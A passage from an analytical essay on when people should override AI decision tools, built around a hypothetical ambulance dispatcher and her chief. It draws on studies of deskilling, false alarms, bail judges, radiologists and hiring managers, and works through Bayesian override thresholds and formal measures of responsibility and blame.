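Randomised experiments give firmer evidence about cause, though on much simpler tasks. Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, gave some participants an AI assistant for a series of fraction problems, then removed it without warning. On the last three problems, the AI group solved 57% and the control group 74%. That gap was probably too large, because the researchers had excluded people who solved too few of the early problems. This removed weak participants from the control group, while weak participants in the AI group stayed in because the AI had helped them. In a second experiment,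 the researchers fixed this by testing participants beforehand, and the gap shrank to 71% against 77%.

These sessions lasted about a quarter of an hour, which is too short for anyone to forget fractions. More likely, the control group had been practising while many of the others copied answers. Participants who said they had used the AI mainly for direct answers later solved 65%, while those who had asked it for hints or clarifications solved 76%. Participants chose how to use the AI, so this comparison is only suggestive, but *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) similarly found that how well people later did on logic puzzles depended more on how much independent reasoning they had kept up than on how often they had asked for help.

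The dispatcher's screen gives her a direct answer on every call. This is more worrying for a recruit who has never rated calls alone than for someone with twenty years of experience. *Shaping the Future of AI in Organ Transplantation*, a position paper from the European Society for Organ Transplantation, uses the term "never-skilling" for people who come to rely on AI before learning the job.

This evidence gives the chief good reason to worry about loss of skill, but it only weakly supports presuming that any particular dispatcher has lost it. We would normally expect someone who has lost skill or stopped paying attention to accept the AI's decisions, including its mistakes. The dispatcher rejected a correct one, so anyone who blames automation for her override also has to explain why she trusted the AI too little.

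### How false alarms teach staff to dismiss true ones

False alarms are the most plausible explanation. An AI can be right on 95% of calls and still raise many false alarms. Suppose that 50 of every 1,000 calls are truly urgent, and the AI rates those 50 and 50 others as urgent. It is right on 950 calls, but half of its urgent ratings are wrong. The chief reads a report of 95% accuracy, while the dispatcher sees half of the ambulances rushed out on those ratings go to people who didn't need them.

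Real systems can be much worse. In the Copenhagen trial of cardiac arrest detection, a dispatcher who dismissed every one of the model's alarms would have been right more than four times in five. The dispatchers in the trial recognised most of the arrests that the model flagged, but they knew they were taking part in a study of an unfamiliar tool. After a year of such alarms, they might have been less patient.

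The feedback she gets is also lopsided. The ambulance crew will probably complain to her if she leaves an urgent rating in place and the patient turns out to be fine. But if she wrongly lowers a rating, the patient usually gets an ambulance a little later and survives, and nobody tells her that she took a risk. Her experience can therefore lead her to believe, in good faith, that the AI's ratings are too high.

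False alarms also wear people down. Pedersen and colleagues note that false markings on the screen could exhaust endoscopists and that some found the AI's sound signal disturbing.

A dispatcher who has come to doubt the AI in this way isn't necessarily showing algorithm aversion, because she may be right that half of the urgent ratings are unnecessary. But she is wrong to think this justifies lowering a particular one. If she can't tell which half a call belongs to, she should leave its rating alone, because a death is much worse than a needless trip.

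Some of the fault then lies with whoever decided how readily the AI should rate a call as urgent. A cautious setting catches more sick patients but also produces more false alarms. The chief may have been right to accept that trade, but he should have explained it to the dispatchers, so that they would see a needless trip as a result of caution and not as proof that the AI was no good. Failing to do this is not strictly a case of automating too much, because the chief could have reduced wrong overrides by adjusting or explaining the setting while delegating just as many decisions to the AI.

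### The moral crumple zone

People who think the dispatcher is a scapegoat often cite Madeleine Clare Elish's idea of a moral crumple zone. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) argues that people who work with automated systems may get the blame for an event even though they had limited control over what the system did. The front of a car crumples in a crash to protect the driver, but EPIC, an organisation that promotes ethnography, explains that a moral crumple zone protects the technological system at the expense of the nearest human operator.

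Elish's concept presupposes that the overall system has malfunctioned and that the human had little control. The dispatcher's case does not easily meet either condition, because the AI gave the right rating and she could have saved the patient by doing nothing. The Straits Times' *Why it's hard for humans to have the final say over AI* applies the concept to people who have to approve the output of very fast systems and tend to trust them too much, whereas the dispatcher trusted her system too little.

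The concept can still fit if the "system" includes her training and the terms of the override. Elish's cases give some support for this broad reading, since they include Three Mile Island, where the pumps worked correctly. But other equipment there had failed or misled the operators. In the ambulance example, unless her screen was misleading, only the way the chief prepared her could count as a malfunction.

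That is too loose. Every employee has a manager who could have trained her better, and if that were enough, no employee would ever be to blame. The term fits the dispatcher only if somebody else's decision made this kind of mistake likely and blaming her would hide that decision. It fits if the chief let her go for months without practice or feedback, but not if he provided both and she ignored them.

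Elish's idea does suggest that investigators are more likely to look no further than the dispatcher when the AI's rating was correct. After a malfunction they have to examine the machine, which may lead them to the people who bought it and set it up, but they may see no reason to examine a machine that was right.

### Whether more automation would have been better

One objection to this view is that the AI rated calls more accurately than the staff, and a binding rating would have prevented this death. If dispatchers lose their skill as the AI takes over, their overrides will get worse, which is a reason to take the override away. Giving work back to them would expose more patients to less accurate ratings. On the chief's figures, every 100 calls that dispatchers rate by themselves for practice will produce about 20 wrong priorities instead of five.

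The used-car experiment had a similar result. The AI alone was right 75% of the time. People who had its advice and could override it were right between 61.8% and 66.9% of the time, depending on what they saw, so every group would have done better by always accepting the advice.

The objection is a good argument for a binding rating, but the chief didn't choose one. He kept the dispatchers as a safeguard, presumably because he didn't want to leave patients exposed when the AI mixes up two callers. Since he relied on the dispatchers, he had to make sure they could do the job. Porter and colleagues, who want duties to be achievable, think it is unrealistic to expect a human to take over instantly from a self-driving vehicle. It is just as unrealistic to expect a dispatcher to catch the AI's rare mistakes if she hasn't judged a call for herself in months.

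A dispatcher can keep up her skills without putting patients at risk. Airline pilots sometimes fly by hand to stay in practice, and the transplant society recommends periodic "AI-off" practice for doctors. A dispatcher could do the same with recorded calls, rating each one before she sees the AI's answer and then learning what the ambulance crew found. This would take an hour or two a month and give her back the repetition and correction she lost to automation. None of the studies above tested whether it would improve her overrides, so that remains an assumption, but the chief could check it by comparing her downgrades before and after the training.

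The chief can't claim that the problem was unforeseeable. Bainbridge described it in 1983, and Budzyń and colleagues note that a European guideline warned endoscopists about it in 2019. The evidence that it happens is still thin, so he had a duty to check whether his dispatchers were getting worse, but not to assume that they would.

### Telling this diagnosis from too much authority

It matters which of the two criticisms of the chief is true, because the remedies differ. If he left staff too much authority, he should narrow the override, but if he automated without keeping them in practice, he could also train them. An investigator can look for several kinds of evidence to tell which is true.

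| Evidence | Suggests too much automation | Suggests too much authority |
|---|---|---|
| Dispatchers' accuracy on recorded calls with the AI's rating hidden | Well below the 80% they scored before the launch | Still about 80% |
| Record of downgrades since the launch | Mostly right at first, then increasingly wrong | Mostly wrong from the first week |
| Response of experienced dispatchers from a service without AI to this call | They would have treated it as urgent | They would have lowered it too |
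| Practice and feedback since the launch | Little or none | Regular, with no improvement in overrides |

The hidden-rating test is the most useful because it comes closest to measuring lost skill directly. It needs recordings about as difficult as the calls in the chief's original comparison, and ideally the same dispatchers. Even then, a fall in scores could have another cause, such as staff being more tired. Scores from a similar service that never bought an AI would help rule that out.

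The record of downgrades is easier to get but also easier to misread. Downgrades could become less accurate because the AI has improved and dispatchers have fewer mistakes to correct, so an investigator would have to check whether the developer had updated the AI.

Without such evidence, too much authority is the safer diagnosis in the ambulance example. The dispatchers already got one call in five wrong before the AI arrived, so lost skill isn't needed to explain why one of them misjudged this call. Even if their accuracy had since dropped from 80% to 70%, their old error rate would account for two-thirds of their errors. Too much automation is a much more convincing diagnosis for a recruit who joined after the launch. She may never have rated a call without the AI, and the chief would have no evidence that she had ever been able to.

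## Was the override a bad decision when it was made?

The criticisms of the chief and of the dispatcher both assume that lowering the rating was a bad decision. Inferring this from the death would be outcome bias, and the fact that the AI turned out to be right doesn't establish it either. The dispatcher had to decide based on what she knew during the call, which included details about the caller and the fact that the AI disagreed with her. The chief's accuracy figures are nearly enough to work out how much that disagreement should have worried her.

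### How often the AI is right when the two disagree

Suppose half of all calls are urgent and half are not. The AI is right on 95% of each kind, and the dispatcher on 80%. Suppose also that their errors are independent, so she is as likely to be right on a call the AI gets wrong as on any other. Then 1,000 calls divide as follows.

| | Dispatcher right | Dispatcher wrong |
|---|---|---|
| AI right | 760 | 190 |
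| AI wrong | 40 | 10 |

She and the AI disagree on 230 calls, and the AI is right on 190 of those. If she never overrides, the service makes the AI's 50 errors. If she overrides every time she disagrees, it makes her 200. If she overrode only on the 40 calls where she is right and the AI is wrong, the service would make ten errors, on the calls that both get wrong.

The override could therefore remove four-fifths of the AI's errors, which is a good reason to have one. But she has to pick out the right 40 calls from 230, and her overrides avoid adding errors overall only if at least half of them are right. Tossing a coin at each disagreement would leave the service with 125 errors.

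### How strong her evidence has to be

If all the dispatcher knows is that she and the AI disagree, the odds are 190 to 40, or 4.75 to 1, that the AI is right. Dividing the AI's odds of being right (19 to 1) by hers (4 to 1) gives the same result.

If both kinds of error are equally bad, she needs further evidence about this call to justify an override. Among calls on which she and the AI disagree, that evidence must be more than 4.75 times as likely to appear when the AI is wrong as when it is right. Suppose that dispatchers hear the patient chatting normally in the background on 30% of the disagreements where the AI is wrong (12 of the 40 calls) and on 5% of those where it is right (nine or ten of the 190). This evidence is six times as likely to appear when the AI is wrong, so a dispatcher who overrides on it will be right slightly more often than not.

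The 80% figure already reflects her overall impression of the call, so that impression isn't further evidence. Feeling sure is further evidence only if she is right more often when she feels sure. If the AI has the caller's words in its transcript, it has probably taken them into account, so she can't simply count them as new evidence for her view.

### When one mistake is much worse than the other

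Suppose now that a missed emergency is 20 times as bad as a needless dispatch. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) give the general rule for such decisions in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, a study of radiologists. A decision-maker should act as if the condition is present when the odds that it is exceed the harm of a false alarm divided by the harm of a miss. The dispatcher should therefore treat a call as urgent unless the odds are better than 20 to 1 that it isn't.

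When the AI rates a call urgent and she disagrees, the odds start at 4.75 to 1 in favour of urgency. To bring them to 20 to 1 against, she needs further evidence that favours "the AI is wrong" by 95 to 1 (20 × 4.75). The patient's chatting favours it by only 6 to 1.

When she thinks a call is urgent and the AI doesn't, however, she should raise the rating without further evidence. The odds are 4.75 to 1 that the call isn't urgent, but they would have to exceed 20 to 1 to justify leaving the low rating in place. The table compares her options over the same 1,000 calls, counting a needless dispatch as one unit of loss.

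| What she does when she disagrees | Missed emergencies | Needless dispatches | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never overrides | 25 | 25 | 525 |
| Always overrides | 100 | 100 | 2,100 |
| Only lowers ratings | 120 | 5 | 2,405 |
| Only raises ratings | 5 | 120 | 220 |
| Overrides only when she is right | 5 | 5 | 105 |

A dispatcher who overrides the AI only to raise ratings makes 125 errors, compared with the AI's 50, but her errors cost the service less than half as much. If the service judged dispatchers by their number of wrong overrides, she would look worse than a colleague who never overrides the AI.

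The figure of 20 is invented, and the harm from a needless dispatch varies from night to night. If only one ambulance is free and another caller may be having a heart attack, sending it to the wrong patient can kill someone. The evidence needed for a downgrade is 4.75 times the ratio of the two harms, so if a missed emergency is only five times as bad as a needless dispatch, she needs evidence of about 24 to 1. In the example, the ambulance went to someone else first, so how good her decision was depends partly on how badly that person needed it.

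Even a downgrade that passes the test can end in a death. If the odds are just over 20 to 1 that a patient isn't seriously ill, lowering the rating is the better decision, but nearly one in 21 such decisions will miss an emergency.

### What changes when the assumptions do

The 95 to 1 threshold is only as reliable as its assumptions. Each alternative below changes one assumption and keeps the others, including the cost ratio of 20.

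| Assumption | Odds when the AI says urgent and she disagrees | Evidence needed for a downgrade |
|---|---|---|
| Original example | 4.75 to 1 that it is urgent | 95 to 1 |
| One call in ten is urgent | 1.9 to 1 that it is not | About 11 to 1 |
| She shares half of the AI's errors | 7 to 1 that it is urgent | 140 to 1 |
| The AI is right 60% of the time for this group of callers | 2.7 to 1 that it is not | 7.5 to 1 |
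| The AI is right 99% of the time | 24.75 to 1 that it is urgent | 495 to 1 |

The strength of the evidence she needs also depends on the share of urgent calls. If only one in ten is urgent, she and the AI still disagree 230 times and the AI is still right in 190 of them, but most of its correct ratings in those disagreements are now "not urgent". When it rates a call urgent and she disagrees, she is more often right than wrong. She still shouldn't lower the rating just because she disagrees, since missing an urgent call does so much harm, but ordinary good evidence might be enough. In that service she also needs some evidence to raise a rating, favoring "urgent" by about 2 to 1.

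The dispatcher's errors and the AI's are probably not independent, because both rely on the same caller, who may mislead them by describing a heart attack as indigestion. If the dispatcher is also wrong on half of the AI's 50 errors, she can correct only 25 of them, while she is wrong on 175 calls that the AI gets right. If she were wrong on all 50, no override could help. Even if she were right on every call the AI got wrong, the odds would be 4 to 1 against her, so less overlap between their errors would improve her position only a little.

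A weakness on one group of callers makes much more difference. Suppose the AI is right on only 60% of calls from people with a strong accent, who make 50 of the 1,000 calls, and the dispatcher is right on 80% as usual. The AI can still be right on 95% of calls overall. To lower an urgent rating, she needs evidence of 7.5 to 1 for these callers and about 153 to 1 for everyone else, because the AI is slightly better on the other calls than its average. If the chief knew of such a weakness and gave dispatchers only the 95% figure, he told them to trust the AI too much on some calls and too little on the rest. But if the dispatcher understood these callers no better than the AI did, she could not tell from a disagreement which of them was right.

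### Hiring managers and merchants

Field studies can measure how well people choose when to override. Most of the well-designed ones are about scoring systems much simpler than current AI models, so they are better evidence about people than about AI.

*Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2015) studied 15 firms that employed people in low-skilled service jobs and had adopted an online test. The test gave each applicant a green, yellow or red score, and managers could still hire whomever they preferred. The firms introduced it at different times in different places, so the researchers could compare workers hired with and without it. Those hired with the test stayed about 25% longer. This mattered to the firms because the median worker left after 99 days, several weeks of which were paid training.

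The researchers then counted exceptions, such as hiring a yellow applicant while a green one went without a job. Workers stayed for about 6% less time for each standard deviation increase in their manager's exception rate, even when the researchers compared managers at the same location with similar applicants. If managers had made exceptions only when an interview told them something useful, those who made more of them should have hired better people. Managers who made many exceptions weren't obviously giving up longer stays for higher productivity, since their workers' output per hour, where firms recorded it, was no better.

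The researchers could see who took a job but not who turned one down, which is a weakness of the study. Some yellow applicants may have been counted as exceptions when every green applicant had already refused the job. Hoffman and colleagues partly address this by looking at green applicants whom a manager passed over and hired in a later month. These green applicants stayed about 4% longer than the yellow applicants hired ahead of them, a difference that could be due to chance. When managers had hired a red applicant first, the green applicants they hired later stayed about 14% longer.

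Saravanan Kesavan and Tarun Kushwaha analysed a field experiment in which a retailer of replacement car parts let its merchants override a data-driven tool. The overrides reduced profitability by 5.77% overall. They increased it for products in the growth stage but reduced it for mature and declining ones. Newer products have less sales history for an algorithm to learn from, which probably explains why experienced merchants had more to add. George Mason University's *In an Algorithmic Workplace, How Can Humans Excel?* (2021) concludes that companies should collect the information that only their merchants have and add it to the algorithm's decisions. At this retailer, merchants might choose which products to stock and leave the algorithm to divide them among the stores.

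The merchants' results follow the same pattern as the calls from people with a strong accent. Overriding the AI can be a bad choice on average but a good one for a recognisable group of cases. A dispatcher whose service knew which calls belonged to such a group could defend a downgrade much more easily than one who had only the overall figures.

### Child-welfare workers who caught a faulty score

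A technical fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, gave researchers a rare chance to see whether staff notice when a tool is wrong. Call workers at the county's child abuse and neglect hotline decide which reports to investigate. In August 2016 the county gave them a tool that turns hundreds of items of administrative data into a risk score from 1 to 20. Workers needed a supervisor's approval not to investigate the cases with the highest predicted risk that a child would have to leave home.

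The county later discovered that the tool had been miscalculating some of its inputs, partly because database queries wrongly returned zeros. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, recalculated the scores and compared them with the scores workers had seen. Workers were less likely to follow the tool when its score was wrong, even when overriding it required a supervisor's approval.

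They could do this because they heard the call and could look up the family's records themselves. *The State of AI Ethics Report (October 2020)* stresses in its summary of the study that the workers had access to the correct history when the tool was miscalculating it. The dispatcher also hears the call, but she may have nothing to look up. Her position would be closer to the call workers' if she could see the AI's transcript and notice that it had misheard a word.

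The study measures success against the score that a working tool would have shown, not against what later happened to the children. A worker who correctly ignored a faulty score may therefore still have misjudged the family. The errors were also often mild, and De-Arteaga and colleagues note that the county never expected workers to follow the score in every case, because they had to consider more than risk. But the results show that experienced staff can override selectively, as the dispatcher needs to do.

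### Radiologists who gave the AI too little weight

Agarwal and colleagues ran an experiment in which 227 radiologists judged chest X-rays from 324 past patients. The experimental design makes it easier to say why professionals go wrong. Sometimes the radiologists saw only the X-ray, and sometimes they also saw an AI's prediction, the patient's clinical history, or both. Five experienced specialists set the standard for a correct answer.

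The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. Seeing its predictions moved their answers about 18% closer to the AI's but didn't make them more accurate on average. The clinical history, which the AI lacked, did improve their answers. The radiologists therefore had useful information of their own but were poor at combining it with the AI's predictions.

The average combines benefits in some cases with harm in others. The AI's predictions helped when the AI was confident that a disease was absent and did harm when it was uncertain. They also helped radiologists who were unsure and harmed those who, without the AI, had been confident that nothing was wrong.

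Two mistakes best explain the pattern. Radiologists gave the AI's evidence about a quarter of the weight it deserved, measured on a logarithmic scale, and their own evidence nearly full weight. They also treated the AI's prediction as independent of their own reading, although both came from the same X-ray.

In the ambulance example, the AI's rating should count for 19 to 1 and the dispatcher's impression for 4 to 1. If she made the first mistake, with the radiologists' weights of 0.26 and 0.88, these would shrink to about 2.2 to 1 and 3.4 to 1. She would then trust her own impression in every disagreement, and the service would make 200 errors instead of 50, even though she thought she was taking the AI into account. Nobody has measured these weights for dispatchers, so the example only illustrates how a sincere effort to be balanced can fail.

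The experiment put no patients at risk, and the AI was a 2019 model that used only images, but two 2026 studies of other tasks had similar results. In Mishra and colleagues' used-car experiment, only about a third of the overrides corrected wrong advice, well short of the half needed to break even. Spangler and colleagues estimated that Swedish dispatchers would have done slightly better by always following the AI.

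More accurate models will make good overrides rarer. When an AI is right on 99% of calls, a dispatcher has only ten errors to correct in every 1,000 calls, and the evidence needed to justify a downgrade rises to 495 to 1. A model that works from the sound of the call instead of a transcript would also have some of the information that only she has now. But neither improvement would protect a service whose AI is excellent on average and poor with one group of callers.

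### The minority who override well

These averages are a poor guide to any one employee. The best evidence comes from *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023), which studied 62 bail judges in a large city in the mid-Atlantic United States. For each defendant, the judges saw a report with risk scores and a recommendation to release or detain. They could override the recommendation for any reason, and did so in 18% of 37,855 cases. By law, they were to consider only the risk that the defendant would miss a court date or be arrested again before the case ended.

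The researchers compared each judge with how the algorithm would have done if it had released the same proportion of defendants, so that they wouldn't mistake strictness or leniency for poor prediction. The same distinction matters for dispatchers, because one who lowers many ratings may judge patients accurately but care more than the chief does about keeping ambulances free.

Judges' discretion raised the rate of missed court dates and new arrests by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%. About 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm, while the other 10% did better. Nearly 70% of judges chose which cases to override no better than chance.

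The good judges overrode about as often as the other judges, and for defendants who looked similar on paper. The two groups had about the same experience, although fewer of the good judges had worked in law enforcement. They seem to have differed in how they used private information. In a survey, the good judges said they gave more weight to mental health, drug use and money, while the other judges gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. The other judges were also more likely to detain low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which someone else had been arrested for a serious violent crime while on release. A dispatcher who lowers a rating because the AI was badly wrong about a different caller last week makes a similar mistake.

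Suppose ten dispatchers each override the AI 20 times. One is right 15 times and the other nine are right four times each, so 51 of the 200 overrides are right. A chief who saw only that total might think all ten have poor judgement about when to override the AI, including the one who was usually right.

It takes a lot of data, however, to tell which dispatchers override the AI well. Angelova and colleagues had about 600 cases per judge and could estimate what share of judges beat the algorithm, but their estimates for individual judges were generally too imprecise to identify those judges reliably. If a dispatcher makes three wrong downgrades in a year, or three right ones, the result may be luck. Investigators will usually learn more from listening to the call in question than from the dispatcher's record.

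### Why records of overrides mislead

Records can also mislead because they show the outcome of only one of the two decisions. If a judge detains a defendant whom the algorithm would have released, nobody learns whether he would have come to court. In the bail study, the share of judges who do worse than the algorithm could be as low as 0% or as high as 98%, depending on whether one assumes that all or none of the detained defendants would have misbehaved if released.

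The researchers could narrow this range because defendants who arrived at the same time were assigned to judges more or less at random. Some judges released nearly everyone with a low risk score. How those defendants behaved shows roughly how all defendants with such scores would behave if released, including those whom stricter judges detained.

An ambulance service has an advantage over a court, because a crew usually examines the patient whatever the call's priority and can say whether he was seriously ill. The service loses this advantage if a downgraded caller goes to a nurse line and no crew attends. Delay can also make a downgrade look worse than it was, because a patient who was only moderately ill during the call may be in a critical condition when a late ambulance reaches him. The service could borrow the researchers' approach by comparing the patients of dispatchers who often lower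 urgent ratings with those of dispatchers who rarely do, provided the software assigns calls without regard to who is on duty.

Investigators who start with cases that ended in death will also miss the downgrades that freed an ambulance for a patient who needed it. A fair record would include a random sample of overrides and some cases in which the dispatcher silently disagreed with the AI's rating and let it stand.

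People also sometimes follow a machine's recommendation without agreeing with it. In a natural experiment with bail judges, Albright, in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, found that a recommendation of leniency made lenient decisions 30–40% more common in marginal cases. She suggests that a recommendation can change the consequences of a decision for the person who makes it. Fear of criticism may have a similar effect. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that just before a vote, judges facing re-election became much more likely to follow advice to detain high-risk defendants, with little change in misconduct. If dispatchers mostly follow the AI even when they disagree with it, they will tend to override it only when they feel strongly, and those few overrides will be weak evidence of how well they would choose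 if they overrode it more often.

### What an investigator would need to know

An investigator should begin with the recording and the dispatcher's screen, to find out what she knew that the AI didn't. If she heard the patient chatting, the service can estimate how strongly that suggested he was well by counting how often, in earlier disagreements with the AI, dispatchers heard chatting when the patient was ill and when he wasn't. It is hard to verify a 95 to 1 threshold this way, because it takes hundreds of calls to show that a sign hardly ever accompanies a real emergency. In practice, only facts like Meehl's broken leg will clearly meet the threshold, such as a crew reporting that the patient is walking home.

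The investigator also needs the AI's record on similar calls, the proportion of calls that are urgent, and the number of ambulances free at the time, because together these can change whether the override was a bad decision. In the original example, hearing the patient chatting falls far short of justifying a downgrade. But if the caller had a strong accent, the AI was right on only 60% of such calls, and one call in ten was urgent, the odds were 24 to 1 that the patient was not an emergency even before she heard him chatting. In that case, her ordinary impression alone would have been enough to make lowering the rating the better decision.

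An override that falls short of the threshold is a mistake even judged by what was known at the time, but it isn't necessarily unreasonable. Nobody can calculate likelihood ratios while a caller is shouting for help. But one can expect a dispatcher to know roughly how the AI's judgement compares with hers (if the chief has told her), to know that lowering a rating needs much better grounds than raising one, and to ask an obvious question when there is time. If she could have asked whether the patient was breathing normally and didn't, her failure to ask is easier to criticise than her estimate of the odds.

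To call the override unreasonable, an investigator therefore has to show that it was a poor decision on any plausible view of the facts the dispatcher had, and that someone with her training and time could have seen this. Downgrading a call because the caller's manner was irritating would normally meet that standard, but downgrading it because the patient was chatting would not, unless the service had taught its dispatchers that people in serious danger can often talk. If the service has kept no record of its disagreements with the AI, an investigator can still fault a dispatcher who didn't listen, but can't condemn a careful one just by citing the 95%.

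## Can responsibility be divided by calculation?

If investigators conclude from the recording that the dispatcher should have left the rating alone, they still have to weigh her part in the death against that of the chief, who let her change it. Computer scientists and engineers have proposed formulas for doing this. The formulas give very different figures for the same death, mostly because they measure different things under the names "responsibility" and "blame".

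### How close an act came to being decisive

The simplest formula extends the but-for test. Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, give each cause of an outcome a degree of responsibility of

1 / (k + 1),

where k is the smallest number of other things that would have to change before the outcome depended on that cause alone. Anything that is not a cause scores 0. If a candidate wins an election 11–0, five other voters would have to switch before any one supporter's vote became decisive, so each supporter scores 1/6. If the candidate wins 6–5, each supporter scores 1.

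The dispatcher could have saved the patient by leaving the rating alone, and the chief could have done so by locking the controls. Nothing else would have had to change in either case, so k is 0 and her override and his permission each score 1. The scores add up to 2, so they can't be shares of a whole. Each score means only that the person could have prevented the death alone. Anyone who holds the dispatcher fully responsible because her act was decisive must hold the chief fully responsible for the same reason.

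Now suppose the chief had required a majority vote of three dispatchers for each override. If they vote 3–0 to lower the rating, each scores 1/2, because one colleague would have to switch before her own vote became decisive. If they vote 2–1, the two who wanted the override score 1 each. A third mistaken vote therefore lowers the other two voters' scores from 1 to 1/2.

Chockler and Halpern concede that "degree of criticality" might have been a better name for their measure than "degree of responsibility". *From Verification to Causality-based Explications* (2021) adds that the measure ignores how many different minimal sets of changes would work. It also points out that the values may rank causes without meaning anything in themselves, so a voter with a score of 1/2 isn't necessarily half responsible.

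The score also depends on how the investigator describes the situation. In the earlier case, the supervisor would have lowered the rating if the dispatcher hadn't. He in fact did nothing, so the investigator can consider a scenario in which she leaves the rating alone and he still does nothing. The patient lives in that scenario, so she scores 1. But if the investigator thinks that scenario is unrealistic, the supervisor's intention has to change before the outcome depends on her, and she scores 1/2. Halpern (2014) accepts in *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* that there may be no single right model. He considers this an advantage, because people can then argue openly about which model better describes the world.

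### What a person should have expected

Chockler and Halpern's second measure, the degree of blame, takes account of what a person believed before acting. It lists the situations she thought possible, and averages her degree of responsibility over them:

degree of blame = Σ (probability of a situation × degree of responsibility in it)

In their example, ten marksmen shoot a prisoner. One rifle has live bullets, but none of the marksmen knows which. The man who fired the live bullets has a degree of responsibility of 1 and the others have 0, but each has a degree of blame of 1/10.

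Suppose that delay always kills an urgent patient, and that the dispatcher knows only that she and the AI disagree. The AI is right in 190 of 230 such disagreements, so her degree of blame for lowering an urgent rating is 190/230, or about 0.83. If delay killed only one urgent patient in ten, her degree of blame would be 0.083. If delay always kills but she also hears the patient chatting normally, it falls from 0.83 to 0.44.

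These figures depend on the dispatcher's beliefs. If she had thought she was as accurate as the AI, she would have expected to be wrong half the time when they disagreed, so her figure would be 0.5. Chockler and Halpern discuss a doctor who doesn't know that a drug is dangerous for people with high blood pressure. His degree of blame is 0 given his actual beliefs, but high given the beliefs he would have had if he had read the literature and checked the patient's blood pressure. Similarly, whether the dispatcher's figure should be 0.5 or 0.83 depends on whether she ought to have known how accurate the AI was.

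One can also calculate the figure from what people knew after the death. It would then be 1, because everyone knew by then that the AI had been right. Using that figure to judge how she decided builds outcome bias into the formula.

The degree of blame also doesn't depend on what would have happened otherwise. If she lowers a rating on evidence just strong enough to justify it, at odds of 20 to 1 against serious illness, she still scores about 0.05. She would score the same if the ambulance she freed saved someone else's life. Chockler and Halpern deliberately left out intentions and alternative actions, and say moral judgements need both.

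### This death or some death this year

The chief's degree of blame depends heavily on how one describes the outcome. Suppose the service takes 20,000 calls a year, and when he allowed overrides he should have expected one call in 10,000 to end in a death because a dispatcher had lowered a correct rating. His degree of blame is then 0.0001 for the death of this patient on this call, but 1 − 0.9999^20,000, or about 0.86, for the death of at least one patient in this way during the year.

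His decision and beliefs are the same in both calculations. He looks almost innocent at 0.0001 next to the dispatcher's 0.83, mainly because he made his decision months earlier, while she made hers with the caller on the line. If she takes 1,000 of the year's calls and makes fatal downgrades at the average rate, the chance of at least one such death on her calls is only about 0.1.

The yearly figure fits the chief's decision better, because he was choosing a policy for every call. However, it includes only the patients who die because of overrides, so his score would still be 0.86 even if his policy saved ten patients for each one it killed.

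### Sharing out a fixed total

The Shapley value does produce shares. The mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced it in 1953 to divide the gains from cooperation. One imagines people joining a group one at a time, credits each person with the difference that their arrival makes, and averages the results over every possible order. For person j among n people, the formula is

share of j = Σ [(s − 1)! (n − s)! / n!] × [v(S) − v(S without j)].

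The sum covers every group S that includes j, s is the size of the group, and v(S) is its score.

If the dispatcher's override and the chief's permission were both necessary for the death, whichever person is counted second completes the harm. Each is second in one of the two possible orders, so each gets 1/2 of the responsibility. If the developer who built the override button is also counted, each of the three comes last in two of the six possible orders and gets 1/3. The dispatcher's share falls from 1/2 to 1/3, although her conduct is the same.

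The formula would be easy to exploit. If the override policy had required the signatures of the chief and two other managers, there would be four necessary acts, and each person would get 1/4 of the responsibility. The chief could halve his share by making two colleagues sign. The formula can't prevent this, because someone has to decide whom to count before using it.

Friedenberg and Halpern (2019), in *Blameworthiness in Multi-Agent Settings*, use the Shapley value to divide a group's blame among its members. They score a group by how much its members could have reduced the chance of harm by acting together, and lower the score if doing so would have been burdensome. They start with groups because of an example in which 100 fishermen will destroy a lake's fish if ten or more overfish. Each expects the others to overfish whatever he does, so a measure of what he could have changed alone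 assigns him almost no blame, even though the fishermen are clearly to blame together.

The 3–0 vote raises the same problem. No dispatcher alone could have stopped the override, so an individual measure of this kind gives each of them 0. Any two could have stopped it, so Friedenberg and Halpern's method gives each of the three 1/3 if they could easily have coordinated. Chockler and Halpern's degree of responsibility was 1/2 for each.

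The discount for cost affects the shares in the ambulance example. Suppose the dispatcher and the chief could each certainly have prevented the death. She would have given up nothing by leaving the rating alone, but he would have had to lock the controls and lose a safeguard valuable enough to halve his score. The group scores are then 1 for her, 1/2 for him and 1 for the two together, which makes her share 3/4 and his 1/4. But people who think he left staff too much authority will deny that the safeguard was worth so much, and the formula provides no way to settle that disagreement.

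People who did the right thing can also get a share of the blame. In Friedenberg and Halpern's example of a seven-member committee that rejects a good bill, a member who voted for it has a blameworthiness of 0.022, because she could have put pressure on the others. A colleague who heard the dispatcher misjudge the call and kept quiet might get a similarly small score.

Friedenberg and Halpern rely on a proof that the Shapley value is the only method that meets three conditions. The shares must add up to the group's total. Renaming people must not change their shares. If a person contributes more to every group in one scenario than in another, their share in the first must be at least as large as in the second.

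The condition about totals is the most doubtful. Cooper, whom the paper cites, argues that collective responsibility can't always be divided, just as nobody can say how much of a stew's flavour comes from each ingredient. An unclear instruction from the chief and a dispatcher's habit of acting on hunches might each be fairly harmless alone but dangerous together. Even when we can separate the contributions, blame need not have a fixed total. If two nurses each ignore the same alarm, both can be fully to blame. The condition makes more sense for compensation, because the amount owed does have a total, although courts apply their own legal tests when they assign percentages of fault.

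It is also uncertain whether a faster ambulance would have saved the patient. *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) allows for chance, and notes that one earlier application of the Shapley value assumed that the results of acts were certain.

### Comparing one system with another

Some formulas deal directly with people and AI working together. Qi, Schölkopf and Jin (2024), in *Causal Responsibility Attribution for Human-AI Collaboration*, consider an AI that decides when it is confident and asks a person for help when it isn't. They compare this arrangement, a, with one in which people decide everything, a′:

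δ(a, a′) = max{0, P(harm with a) − P(harm with a′)}

They then reduce the result if the new arrangement saves money or time.

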